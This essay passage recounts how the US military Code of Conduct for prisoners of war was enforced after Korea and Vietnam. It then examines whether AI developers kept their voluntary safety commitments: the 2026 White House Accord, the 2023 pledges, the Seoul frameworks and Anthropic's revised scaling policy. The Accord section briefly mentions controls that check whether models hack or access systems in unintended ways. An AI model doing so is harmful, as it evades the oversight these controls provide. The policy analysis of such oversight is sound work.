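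Edgar Schein, an MIT professor who had supervised the Army's main research on prisoner behaviour during the Korean War, raised a more basic objection in *Roles—Not Rules—for the POW*. He began his discussion of the problems with rules by observing that captivity usually lasts a year or more, and that outsiders find it hard to imagine what that means. The plums were one practical response, since senior officers could revise them, but not the Code, as conditions changed.

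### Did the Code change how prisoners behaved?

The sociologist Albert Biderman argued in his book *March to Calumny* that American prisoners in Korea had behaved as well as prisoners generally have anywhere, according to Time's review, *Collaboration in Korea*. This challenges the first part of the popular case for the Code, which is that Americans collaborated in large numbers in Korea, the President issued a Code, and Americans in Vietnam then resisted. Military officials who wanted tougher discipline had put out the claim that one prisoner in three collaborated. Much of this "collaboration" was trivial or unavoidable, such as writing home on the only paper available, which had doves of peace printed on it. Biderman counted only twelve men out of about 4,000 who had succumbed to brainwashing. He also found that the more serious collaborators were often men who had resisted hardest and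 collapsed after taking more punishment than they could bear, which fits McCain's advice about stopping short of the breaking point.

Biderman wrote in *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* (1957) that he had worked on the Air Force's studies of its returned prisoners since they began. Airmen, however, were fewer than 4 per cent of the Americans captured in Korea. *Broken Soldiers* (Lech, 2000) gives a darker account, in which the North Koreans brutalised thousands of prisoners into speaking and writing in favour of communism.

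These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because much depends on what counts as collaboration. Thousands of men may have signed or said something under pressure without doing anything their comrades would have called a betrayal. After the official screening, only about 4 per cent of the prisoners who came home remained under suspicion. The one-in-three figure has lasted anyway, and Govern and Xenakis (2015), in *The Code of Conduct*, still cite an estimate that 30 per cent collaborated "to some degree". *Brainwashing the cybernetic spectator* (2017), a history of brainwashing on film, reports that experts admitted they had little success in correcting the wider myth either.

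If Biderman is even roughly right, prisoners' conduct did not collapse in Korea, and better conduct in Vietnam would be a smaller improvement than it looked. The two groups also differed in ways that could have affected how well they resisted, with or without a Code. The men in Hanoi were generally better educated than the infantrymen in Korea. McCain thought most of the food in Hanoi was adequate to keep up the prisoners' weight and strength, whereas 38 per cent of the prisoners in Korea had died.

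The evidence from Vietnam is mostly testimony. Some former prisoners told the 1976 committee that they owed their survival to the Code's inspiration, but no one could interview the men who had died in the camps. The committee tried to hear a range of opinion, but it chose its 50 witnesses from names put forward by the services and the Secretary of Defense's office. Five other people and two organisations declined to appear. The committee also told witnesses that it did not want to hear accusations or evidence of misconduct. This was a sensible way to get frank talk about the Code, but it makes the testimony poor evidence of how often people broke it.

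The committee called the training inadequate and inconsistent, but concluded that most returned prisoners had met the Code's high standards. Perhaps the Code's text was enough without good training, or perhaps the men would have resisted even without the Code. Govern and Xenakis argue that the Code works more through training and military culture than through coercion. This is plausible, but the Vietnam record does not show how much of the prisoners' conduct was due to the Code and how much to the culture around it.

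McCain gave the Code much of the credit for the prisoners' "generally admirable record", while acknowledging that his viewpoint was narrow and that he had no statistics. His best evidence comes from a camp called Little Vegas. In one building, about 15 prisoners communicated from dawn to dusk, kept their morale high and resisted well. In another, no more than ten feet away, the men did not keep up communications, and he judged both their morale and their performance unsatisfactory. The camp and the guards were the same, so this comparison is more informative than one between two wars. But men with higher morale may have been more willing to risk tapping on the walls. And since the Code applied in both buildings, the contrast is better evidence about communication than about the Code. McCain also noticed that men captured between 1965 and 1968 had a different attitude from those captured late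 in the war, although the Code was the same for both groups. He attributed the difference to the later prisoners' exposure to the anti-war movement.

Individual cases can show that some prisoners took the Code very seriously. In *Dedication Remarks* (1998), a speech at the National Prisoner of War Museum, McCain said that Lance Sijan, a captured airman, had "obeyed the code to the letter". Sijan overpowered a guard and escaped for several hours, and under torture he refused to give anything beyond what the Code allowed. He was over six feet tall but weighed less than 100 pounds when he reached prison in Hanoi, where he died nearly a month later. Nobody can tell from his story what he would have done without the Code, or how many others tried to follow it as strictly.

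A real test of the Code would compare prisoners who had learned it with similar prisoners in the same camps who had not. The services' disagreement over Article V nearly provided a test of the training, because Air Force men who had been taught to use ruses were held in the same prisons as Navy men who had been taught to give only their name, rank, service number and date of birth. The 1976 committee recorded the friction and guilt that resulted, but published no comparison of how well the two groups had held up.

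McCain wanted Congress or the President to make the Code a legal document, with violators liable to trial under the UCMJ. He thought inspiration and comradeship were not enough, because the threat of punishment was "sometimes the only method" of motivating certain people. He was troubled that the services had already declined to prosecute men accused of far more serious acts than breaking the Code.

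## What happened to prisoners accused of breaking it?

The services were more willing to prosecute after the Korean War, when the Army put men on trial for what they had done in the prison camps. After Vietnam, the Department of Defense left it to former prisoners to accuse one another. None of the ten men accused in 1973 was court-martialled, although the UCMJ still contained the offences that the Army had used after Korea.

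### The Korean trials

By July 1955, courts-martial had convicted six men, all of them enlisted. The Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War reported that one other trial had ended in acquittal, three suspects had resigned, and three more had received a reprimand or a restricted assignment. It expected perhaps fewer than half of the 112 pending cases to go to trial.

According to the committee, the services brought no case to trial if there was evidence of duress or brainwashing. They concentrated on men accused of serious crimes, often against other prisoners. In one case, 180 former prisoners accused an officer of informing, hoarding food and ordering men to sign peace petitions. In another, witnesses said a sergeant had forced a fellow prisoner out into the snow and left him to die. The committee still asked the service secretaries to review all the punishments and reduce any that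 were excessive.

Two corporals, Edward Dickenson and Claude Batchelor, appealed their convictions to the Court of Military Appeals. Both had been held in Camp 5 at Pyoktong, North Korea. They refused to go home in the main prisoner exchange of 1953, then changed their minds.

Dickenson left first, in October 1953, after telling a guard that he had a toothache. A court-martial convicted him of communicating with the enemy without authority, under what was then Article 104 of the UCMJ. Among other things, he had recorded a speech for radio, circulated petitions and written for the camp newspaper. It also convicted him of informing on fellow prisoners to get better treatment, under Article 105, but acquitted him on a second such charge. It sentenced him to ten years' hard labour and a dishonourable discharge.

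In *United States v. Dickenson*, Corporal Dickenson argued that the ban on communicating with the enemy could not apply to a prisoner, who has to talk to his guards to get food and medicine. Chief Judge Robert Quinn replied that Article 104 forbids only communication "without proper authority", and that the laws of war and of humanity authorise a prisoner to ask for what he needs to live. Quinn also noted that Dickenson did not claim on appeal that his captors had forced him to do anything.

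Dickenson also argued that Congress had written Article 105 specifically for prisoners, so no other article could apply to them. Quinn answered with an imaginary prisoner who steals another man's cigarettes and strangles him to avoid arrest. Article 105 does not cover the killer because he is not seeking his captors' favour, so on Dickenson's theory he would go unpunished.

Testimony from a man in Dickenson's squad supports the 1955 committee's view that prisoners had not known what their country expected. He said that in June 1952 Dickenson predicted the Army would court-martial returned prisoners for things like stealing food, but not for writing articles or making recordings. The articles and recordings became part of the case against Dickenson.

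Batchelor faced more serious accusations, and Dickenson testified against him. Judge George Latimer, who wrote the appeal court's opinion, called the evidence of guilt "overwhelming". Batchelor had led Communist study groups and broadcast over the camp loudspeakers. He had written to his home-town newspaper in Texas accusing the United States of germ warfare, and had helped plan an organisation of former prisoners with secret links to the American Communist Party. When the Chinese wanted to know who had been secretly taking photographs, he told them that Private John Megyesi had the camera, and they locked Megyesi up for over two months. At a mock trial in August 1953, he recommended that the Chinese shoot another American. The court-martial sentenced him to life in prison, and the commander who had convened the court reduced the sentence to twenty years.

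His lawyers argued that he had honestly believed he was working for world peace and for the other prisoners, because Communist pressure had made him psychotic. The court-martial heard conflicting psychiatric evidence and rejected the insanity claim. Latimer held that Article 104 does not require intent to betray one's country, so a good motive was no defence. The lawyers also argued that a man who informs to improve conditions for everyone is not seeking favourable treatment for himself. Latimer rejected this too, because it would let any prisoner decide which comrade to sacrifice for the group.

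Batchelor also claimed that he had an amnesty. In December 1953 a United Nations officer had told the remaining prisoners over a loudspeaker that their delay in choosing to go home would not be held against them. Latimer wrote that only the President could have granted an amnesty on the government's behalf without an act of Congress, and that in any case the officer had promised nothing about crimes in the camps. The court upheld the conviction.

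An Army board of review upheld Batchelor's conviction on 1 August 1955. The International Committee of the Red Cross has published the decision as a teaching case, *United States, United States v. Batchelor* (1955). The board rejected the argument that the Geneva Conventions put a prisoner under his captor's authority alone, holding that they protect him from his captor but do not release him from his own country's law.

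Eisenhower issued the Code of Conduct sixteen days after that decision. Neither corporal could have broken it, because it did not exist when they were in the camp, but a court-martial could still convict them of informing and of helping enemy propaganda. Such conduct was already criminal, and the Code later ruled out much of it in plainer language.

The Army could not try everyone it wanted to. The 1955 committee had recommended prosecuting men who had already left the service. Latimer's opinion mentions *Martin v. Young* (1955), in which a federal judge in California held that a court-martial had no jurisdiction over a former soldier accused of similar acts. The judge thought a civilian court could try the man for treason.

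### The officers of the Pueblo

The first large group of Americans to come home from captivity after Eisenhower issued the Code was the crew of the Pueblo, a ship that had been gathering intelligence off North Korea. They had been held for eleven months, but most of the controversy when they returned was about the loss of the ship, which its captain, Commander Lloyd Bucher, had given up without firing a shot.

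The Navy appointed five admirals as a court of inquiry, which began hearings on 20 January 1969. Time reported that the admirals would also examine how the crew had behaved in prison, where the men had signed confessions. In a statement published by the U.S. Navy, the Chief of Naval Operations explained that such a court finds facts and makes recommendations but cannot bring charges.

The admirals recommended a court-martial for Bucher on five charges and for Lieutenant Stephen Harris, who ran the ship's intelligence detachment, on three. The charges against Bucher included letting the North Koreans take the ship while he had the power to resist, following them into port, and failing to destroy secret documents. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Pueblo Scapegoat*, the court of inquiry wrote of Bucher that "he just didn't try". The admirals also recommended letters of reprimand for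 two senior officers ashore and a milder letter of admonition for Bucher's second-in-command.

None of the charges concerned Bucher's conduct in captivity. The admirals praised him for upholding morale "in a superior manner", as Cox (2018) notes in *H-014-1*, a history for the Navy. According to Cox (2019), in *H-025-3*, he had signed a confession after 36 hours, when the North Koreans put a gun to the head of the youngest crew member and threatened to shoot the crew one by one. The Navy later decorated several of his men for resisting interrogation, and gave one of them the Navy Cross.

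It was unclear whether the Code applied to the crew. The Navy first said that it did, then changed its position. It later classified the crew as "illegally detained" and denied them the Prisoner of War Medal until Congress intervened.

The main charge against Bucher resembled the ban on surrender in Article II of the Code. Cox thinks the ship had almost no means of resisting. It had two machine guns, both exposed, and the crew would have needed about ten minutes under fire to clear them of ice and load them. Four torpedo boats and two submarine chasers surrounded the ship, and fighter aircraft circled overhead. Under the department's later distinction between surrender and capture, Bucher would have had a good defence.

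The court of inquiry at first split three to two over whether to recommend trials. Admiral John Hyland, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, condemned Bucher's decision not to fight but recommended only reprimands for him and Harris. The Chief of Naval Operations did not support trials either. On 6 May 1969 John Chafee, the Secretary of the Navy, announced that he would take no disciplinary action against anyone. He said of Bucher and Harris, "They have suffered enough", according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Bucher Trial Quashed*.

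The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the affair gives a different reason for sparing the senior officers: they were not solely responsible for failing to foresee an attack. Public opinion strongly favoured Bucher, whom many Americans saw as a scapegoat for his superiors' mistakes. Chafee said he was not judging anyone's guilt or innocence. His decision spared the crew another ordeal, but it meant that no court decided how much resistance the law requires of a captain in Bucher's position.

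### Vietnam

The Marine Corps tried one returned prisoner, Jon Sweeney, during the Vietnam War. He disappeared during a battle in early 1969, and American monitors later picked up sixteen broadcasts under his name, some of them urging troops to disobey orders or desert. *Prisoners of War, and Others*, a chapter of the Marine Corps' official history of military law in Vietnam, reports that North Vietnam released him in August 1970 and that he told journalists in Stockholm, "I have changed sides".

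At his court-martial in 1971, Sweeney admitted to some of the acts but said he had done them with a gun to his head. By his own account, his captors had kept him away from other American prisoners, and the prosecution had no witness to contradict him. The judge acquitted him of every charge. One senior Marine lawyer called it the worst miscarriage of justice he had seen in the Corps.

When the other prisoners came home in 1973, the Department of Defense steered debriefers away from allegations of misconduct and set two limits on prosecution. David Brahms, a Marine lawyer who helped review the prisoners' cases, recalled that no one would be prosecuted for propaganda statements and that only another prisoner could bring charges. The first rule protected men who had made broadcasts or confessions under torture. It also covered men who had made statements under much less pressure, and the U.S.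 Marine Corps says that some of them later benefited from it.

The second rule left it to former prisoners to bring charges. Theodore Guy, an Air Force lieutenant colonel who had been a prisoner for five years, charged eight enlisted men, five from the Army and three from the Marines. He accused them of mutiny, disobedience, cooperating with the enemy, making propaganda statements and trying to persuade others to disobey.

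James Stockdale, a senior Navy officer who had spent seven and a half years as a prisoner, accused two other officers, Marine Lieutenant Colonel Edison Miller and Navy Captain Walter Wilber. In March, he had reported on prisoners' behaviour in *Captain James Stockdale Report of Code of Conduct Violations* (Stockdale, 1973). His formal charges under the UCMJ included mutiny, disobeying orders by accepting special favours, and informing on other prisoners.

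Their fellow prisoners had apparently tried persuasion first. The Naval Investigative Service's *NIS Report of Investigation re Misconduct by U.S. POWs in Vietnam* (1973) mentions secret efforts to contact Miller and another officer and influence them to obey the Code. It also describes a recorded conversation between the two that a witness found anti-American and "alarming".

The Navy and Marine Corps dealt with the enlisted men first. On 22 June 1973 Rear Admiral Horace Robertson, the Navy's acting chief lawyer, advised the Secretary of the Navy to drop the charges against the three Marines. Many of the charges were for propaganda statements, which the department had already decided not to prosecute, and others did not properly describe an offence. Robertson thought the chance of conviction was marginal and even a guilty verdict would probably bring a light sentence. He also warned that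 former prisoners who testified would face cross-examination about their own conduct in the camps.

The Secretary dropped the charges on 3 July. Six days earlier one of the three, Sergeant Larry Kavanaugh, had shot himself dead. The other two received honourable discharges. According to Brahms, the Army had also decided it did not want to pursue its cases.

The department had helped create two of the problems Robertson raised, by choosing to exempt propaganda statements and by leaving the charges to former prisoners. George Prugh, the Army's chief lawyer, later said that the Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force should have sent senior prosecutors to help the former prisoners draft the charges. The risk to witnesses was harder to avoid, because almost any case about what happened in a cell would depend on men who had been there, many of whom had given way under torture at some point.

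The two officers' cases got more attention. John Warner, the Secretary of the Navy, took charge of them and interviewed 19 former prisoners. The Marine Corps at first wanted to try Miller, but Brahms went through the evidence and advised against it. The Corps' commander, General Robert Cushman, reluctantly signed the letter Brahms had drafted. Warner dismissed the charges and gave each officer a letter of censure. He told Miller he had put his "personal comfort and welfare" above that of his fellow prisoners.

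Wilber accepted his letter of censure and retired. Miller retired as a colonel, because the Marine officers who reviewed prisoners' conduct had not told the promotion board about the allegations against him. His censure had not required a criminal trial, but he spent years trying to have it removed from his record. A district court ordered its removal in 1985, but an appeals court reversed the order. In May 1988, fifteen years after the prisoners came home, a Navy records board decided that the censure was justified.

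### Robert Garwood

The last case began in 1979, when Robert Garwood, a Marine, passed a note to a Finnish businessman in Hanoi to ask whether anyone was interested in an American in Vietnam. The Viet Cong, the Communist forces in the south, had captured him near Da Nang in September 1965. According to the U.S. Marine Corps, they offered to release him in May 1967, and he asked to join them instead. He lived with the guards at a prison camp, carried a weapon, interpreted at interrogations and urged other Americans to change sides.

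General Louis Wilson, then head of the Marine Corps, wanted no mistakes in the case, so he ordered that Garwood be told his legal rights before anyone said anything else to him on his release. The charges were desertion, urging American troops to refuse to fight and to defect, mistreating two prisoners, and communicating with the enemy. The last charge covered wearing the enemy's uniform, carrying its arms and taking a post as an interrogator. The offences could carry the death penalty, but the general who sent the case to trial ruled it out.

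Garwood's court-martial opened in March 1980 and lasted eleven months, the longest in Marine Corps history. Nine of the prosecution's 14 witnesses were former prisoners. The defence argued for a month, mostly through psychiatrists, that his early captivity had been so brutal that he was not mentally responsible for what he did afterwards. On 5 February 1981 the five officers hearing the case convicted him of communicating with the enemy and assaulting a prisoner. They gave him a dishonourable discharge and took away his rank and pay, but did not send him to prison.

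On appeal, Garwood complained that the judge had given several press interviews during the trial, discussing the defence's tactics and one witness's credibility. A military appeal court called this inexcusable but upheld the conviction, because the judge had behaved impartially in court and the officers who reached the verdict had played no part in the interviews. The Court of Military Appeals agreed, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Garwood also sued for nearly fourteen years of back pay and lost.

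Garwood also argued that it was unfair to prosecute him when the services had let others off. The appeal court doubted that anyone else's case was comparable. The Marine Corps' history also treats his case as different, on the grounds that he stopped being a prisoner on the day he refused release. If so, the services convicted no one for their conduct as a prisoner in Vietnam.

### Was it right to be lenient?

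In 1976 the Defense Review Committee criticized the services for investigating misconduct only after senior returnees brought charges. It accepted that the proper authorities had dismissed the charges, but called the investigations "minimal" and the reasons for dismissal "very weak". In the committee's summary, the bitter former prisoners believed the offenders had been "put to no test of justice".

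The committee thought that public feeling had influenced the decisions. Officials apparently believed that exposing a few men's behaviour would damage the almost heroic reputation of all the returned prisoners, and that long trials would bring bad publicity. These are poor reasons to drop a charge of informing, but there were better arguments for leniency.

Torture had made it very hard to say who was to blame, since a prosecutor would have had to show that a particular man had cooperated willingly. A trial could also hurt the people it was supposed to vindicate. Joseph Motelewski, the senior legal adviser to the general who convened Garwood's court-martial, had wanted to discharge Garwood without a trial. He worried about making former prisoners admit in public what they had done under horrible conditions. Like the Pueblo's officers, men who had spent years in a North Vietnamese prison had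 already suffered more than most courts would have made them suffer.

These arguments are strongest for forced statements and weakest for men who voluntarily harmed their comrades. Stockdale insisted that misconduct charges were about character, not about how much pain a man could bear. Latimer had made a similar distinction in Batchelor's case. He wrote that it was "not a pleasant task" to judge such a young man, but that others had stood firm in the same conditions. After Korea, the services had examined each suspect's case and set aside those that involved duress. The Department of Defense could have done the same in 1973 without prosecuting anyone for a confession made under torture. Fewer men might have escaped punishment, but investigators would have had to question hundreds of newly freed prisoners about their worst experiences.

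The 1976 committee drafted a presidential order requiring a review of every returned prisoner's conduct, but reconsidered in its twenty-second session and decided not to send it forward. It settled for compulsory debriefings, which would have given the services more information about misconduct without requiring them to act on it.

A law can help enforce a code only as far as someone chooses to use it. Dickenson and Batchelor went to prison because the Army was willing to investigate and try them. In 1973 the UCMJ still made it a crime to inform on a fellow prisoner for better treatment, but the government refused to bring charges itself and then dropped the ones that former prisoners brought. Stockdale hoped the government would file its own charges after the next war. Brahms, who had advised against trying Miller, later became the Marine Corps' chief lawyer and changed his mind. "We decided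 to let everybody off," he said, adding that if he had to do it again he would court-martial them.

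## Have AI developers kept their voluntary promises?

AI developers have done some of what they promised, but people outside the companies can't tell whether they have kept many of their other promises. When the Army tried Claude Batchelor, the court had a statute that defined the offence and witnesses who had been in the camp. A developer's promise usually doesn't define what would count as a breach, and the people best placed to know whether it was kept work for the company.

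People who accuse a developer of breaking its promise may mean different things. The company may have missed a deadline or skipped a test. It may have rewritten the promise before keeping it became inconvenient. Or the promise may be worded so loosely that almost no conduct would clearly violate it.

### The White House Accord

The newest American promises are in the Accord of 29 September 2026, which Trump published on Truth Social as one page of text and one of signatures. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that the Accord's name uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because Trump prefers that term. The text itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg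 for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

The signers declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company that trains and deploys frontier models, the most capable ones, is to set up four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
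2. An internal team with the power to ensure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The only passage about legal force concerns later turning the measures into laws or regulations. Basu calls this passage vague, and Mascellino reports that the signers committed themselves to the measures whether or not they become law. Making the measures legally binding had little political support at the time. Trump opposed federal legislation on AI, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters that consensus in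 Congress was "elusive", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Trump used the phrase "morally binding" while talking to reporters after the White House meeting. In the same remarks he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into the models because they are so complex. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who use AI to do harm, but Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency that might act against a company for deceiving the public. In context, "morally binding" described the obligation that remained after he had decided against a regulator. Nobody announced a penalty for a signer that breaks its word, or named anyone to decide whether it has.

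The people in the room disagreed about what they had achieved. Zuckerberg, like Amodei, called the Accord "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu took him to mean that the job was done. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

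The September text set no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met with its AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The December list of companies has SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI.

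The dates make the Accord much easier to check. In January, a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is. The dates do less to ensure the quality of the work, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that aims to hold a board meeting and fails has also arguably kept its promise. None of the four layers includes a promise to publish what the auditor finds.

None of the deadlines has passed, so it is too early to say whether the companies have kept the Accord. The best guide is how well they kept earlier promises. Five of the six signers, all except xAI, made a similar promise to the Biden White House in 2023.

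### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023 the seven companies made eight commitments, which the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) grouped under safety, security and trust. The companies promised to test their models, share information about risks and label AI-generated content. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run a copy. The other four commitments were to make it easier for outsiders to report flaws, to report what their models could and could not do, to research the risks to society, and to apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

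Eight more companies signed that September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the main evidence on whether the companies followed through. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on words from the original text. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, making 480 decisions each, and the whole team settled disagreements.

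The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Meta scored 67 per cent and Nvidia 50. Apple was last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The averages for the separate commitments are more informative than the totals:

| Commitment | Average score | Detail behind the score |
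|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated content | 92% | Half the companies made no audio or visual models and could get the points without doing anything |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Share information on risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
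| Test models by attacking them | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every type of risk on the list |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it had helped citizens understand the technology |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

Wang and colleagues give two averages for the security of model weights because they score Palantir, a data-analysis company, inconsistently. The average is 17 per cent with the zero Palantir gets in their text and 23 per cent with the full marks it gets in their table. Both averages are poor, which is worrying because stolen weights would let someone else run the model without the developer's safeguards.

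Companies did best on promises that required little extra of them. All sixteen described what their models can do, which a developer that wants customers would do anyway. Paying outsiders to find faults, or giving a safety team the authority to delay a product, has a less obvious commercial return.

The first seven signers averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent. The early group had two more months to publish material, but both groups had at least fifteen months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If they are right, the scores partly reflect which companies were already inclined to do what the commitments ask. The same explanation could apply to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety at the leading developers,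 which were also the six highest scorers.

Nobody knows what the companies would have done if they had signed nothing. The same difficulty came up with the prisoners in Vietnam, whose good conduct might have owed more to who they were than to the Code of Conduct. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report regularly on what they did about each commitment, partly so that outsiders can see whether signing changed anything.

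### Does a low score mean a broken promise?

The researchers gave a zero where they found no adequate public evidence, and seven of the eight commitments did not require the companies to publish any. A score of 53 per cent therefore does not mean that the companies broke 47 per cent of their promises. A company might guard its weights well and have good reason not to describe how. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company earned each of the security points, so some disclosure is possible.

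Other features of the scoring may make the companies look better than they are. When a company acted both for and against a commitment, the researchers gave it the point. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The high average for labelling AI content includes companies that had nothing to label.

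The scoring also required much judgement. The two scorers agreed on 363 of their 480 decisions, or 76 per cent, but with only two possible answers, two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame the wording of the commitments for much of the disagreement. If two researchers who had spent months on the text often disagreed about whether a company had complied, the company's own staff could probably reach whichever answer they liked.

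Some companies cited evidence that did not clearly show they had met a commitment. Meta claimed to have met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers thought this belonged under public reporting. Salesforce, a business software company, cited its scheme for paying people who find security flaws, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

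Public reporting is the commitment the companies are most likely to have broken, because here they did promise to publish. Their reports were supposed to include the safety evaluations they had carried out. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got the point for this, and the other eleven companies did not.

Even so, the wording of the promises would give any of the eleven companies plenty of room to defend itself. The companies had to disclose evaluations only as far as it was responsible to do so. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than those then on the market, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company that stayed behind the leaders might never have released a model to which the promises applied. In September the White House sensibly changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best, but a company could still argue that a particular release was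 not covered.

For a 2024 article in MIT Technology Review, Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signers what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on testing, watermarks and investment in safety research, but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting. Wang and colleagues reached similar conclusions from different evidence, so the broad pattern is probably right even if some individual scores are wrong.

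### Seoul and the missed deadlines

The commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024 were easier to break because they had a deadline. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

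The sixteen signatories, which Wang and colleagues list, came from more countries than the companies that had signed at the White House. They included Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compiled a list of published frameworks for its paper *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten of the sixteen developers were on it: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their frameworks in 2023, before they made the promise, and Google had published its own a few days before the summit. Mistral, Zhipu, Samsung, IBM, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute were not on the list.

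xAI had met the deadline only with a draft. The company wrote that it would publish a revised version within three months, then missed that date as well and released the finished framework in August 2025. This is about as clear as a broken promise gets in this field. The company chose the deadline, anyone could read a calendar, and nothing happened to xAI except some bad publicity.

Disputes over model documentation have been harder to settle. Developers usually publish a new model with a model card or system card, which describes its abilities, limits and safety tests. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025, in a first release it called experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of violating its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring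 them.

The parliamentarians had the stronger argument about purpose, since a safety report is most useful before the public starts using the model. But the companies that signed the Seoul text promised to be transparent about how they carry out their commitments without setting a deadline, and they were allowed to withhold sensitive commercial information. Google could therefore be late by any ordinary standard without clearly breaching what it had signed.

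OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI avoided the question of whether it had kept its promise by deciding for itself which models the promise covered.

### Anthropic rewrites its own policy

A company can also change its promise. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that influenced many later ones. It sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be and listed the protections each level required. Anthropic promised that if a model needed protections the company did not yet have, it would pause training until those protections were in place.

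In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what other developers did. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept a narrower promise to delay development, chiefly if Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

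Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer stopped while competitors carried on, the less careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It had hoped that its policy would encourage rivals to adopt similar ones and governments to turn them into rules. Rivals had done so to some extent, but governments had moved slowly. Anthropic also said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could achieve some of the strongest security measures alone.

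These are serious reasons, and the one about competition may well be correct. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. A promise to stop is most valuable when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it when rivals were close behind. Chris Painter of METR warned in Time that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually and never reach a point that set off an alarm.

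Anthropic announced the change, explained it and published the new text, so it was not a breach in the ordinary sense. This was better than quietly ignoring the old text, but the company bound by the policy had also written it and could rewrite it. A president could reword the military Code of Conduct, as Carter did with Article V, but a prisoner in Hanoi who was bound by the code could not, however good his reasons.

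The same weakness affects the Seoul commitments. They require a company to keep its models below thresholds that the company itself sets. If a company finds a threshold too demanding, it can revise its framework and still comply, at least on paper, with what it signed. Outsiders can keep copies of old versions so that revisions don't go unnoticed, but without a law they can only complain about the changes. Some American states now have statutes about frameworks, which may change this.

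### Promises that are hard to break

There are sometimes legitimate reasons for loose wording. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and pursue goals other than minimising their legal risk. In 2023 nobody knew what a good safety evaluation looked like, so a detailed rule might have locked in a bad method. Governments also need competitors to agree on one text, and a vague text is easier to sign.

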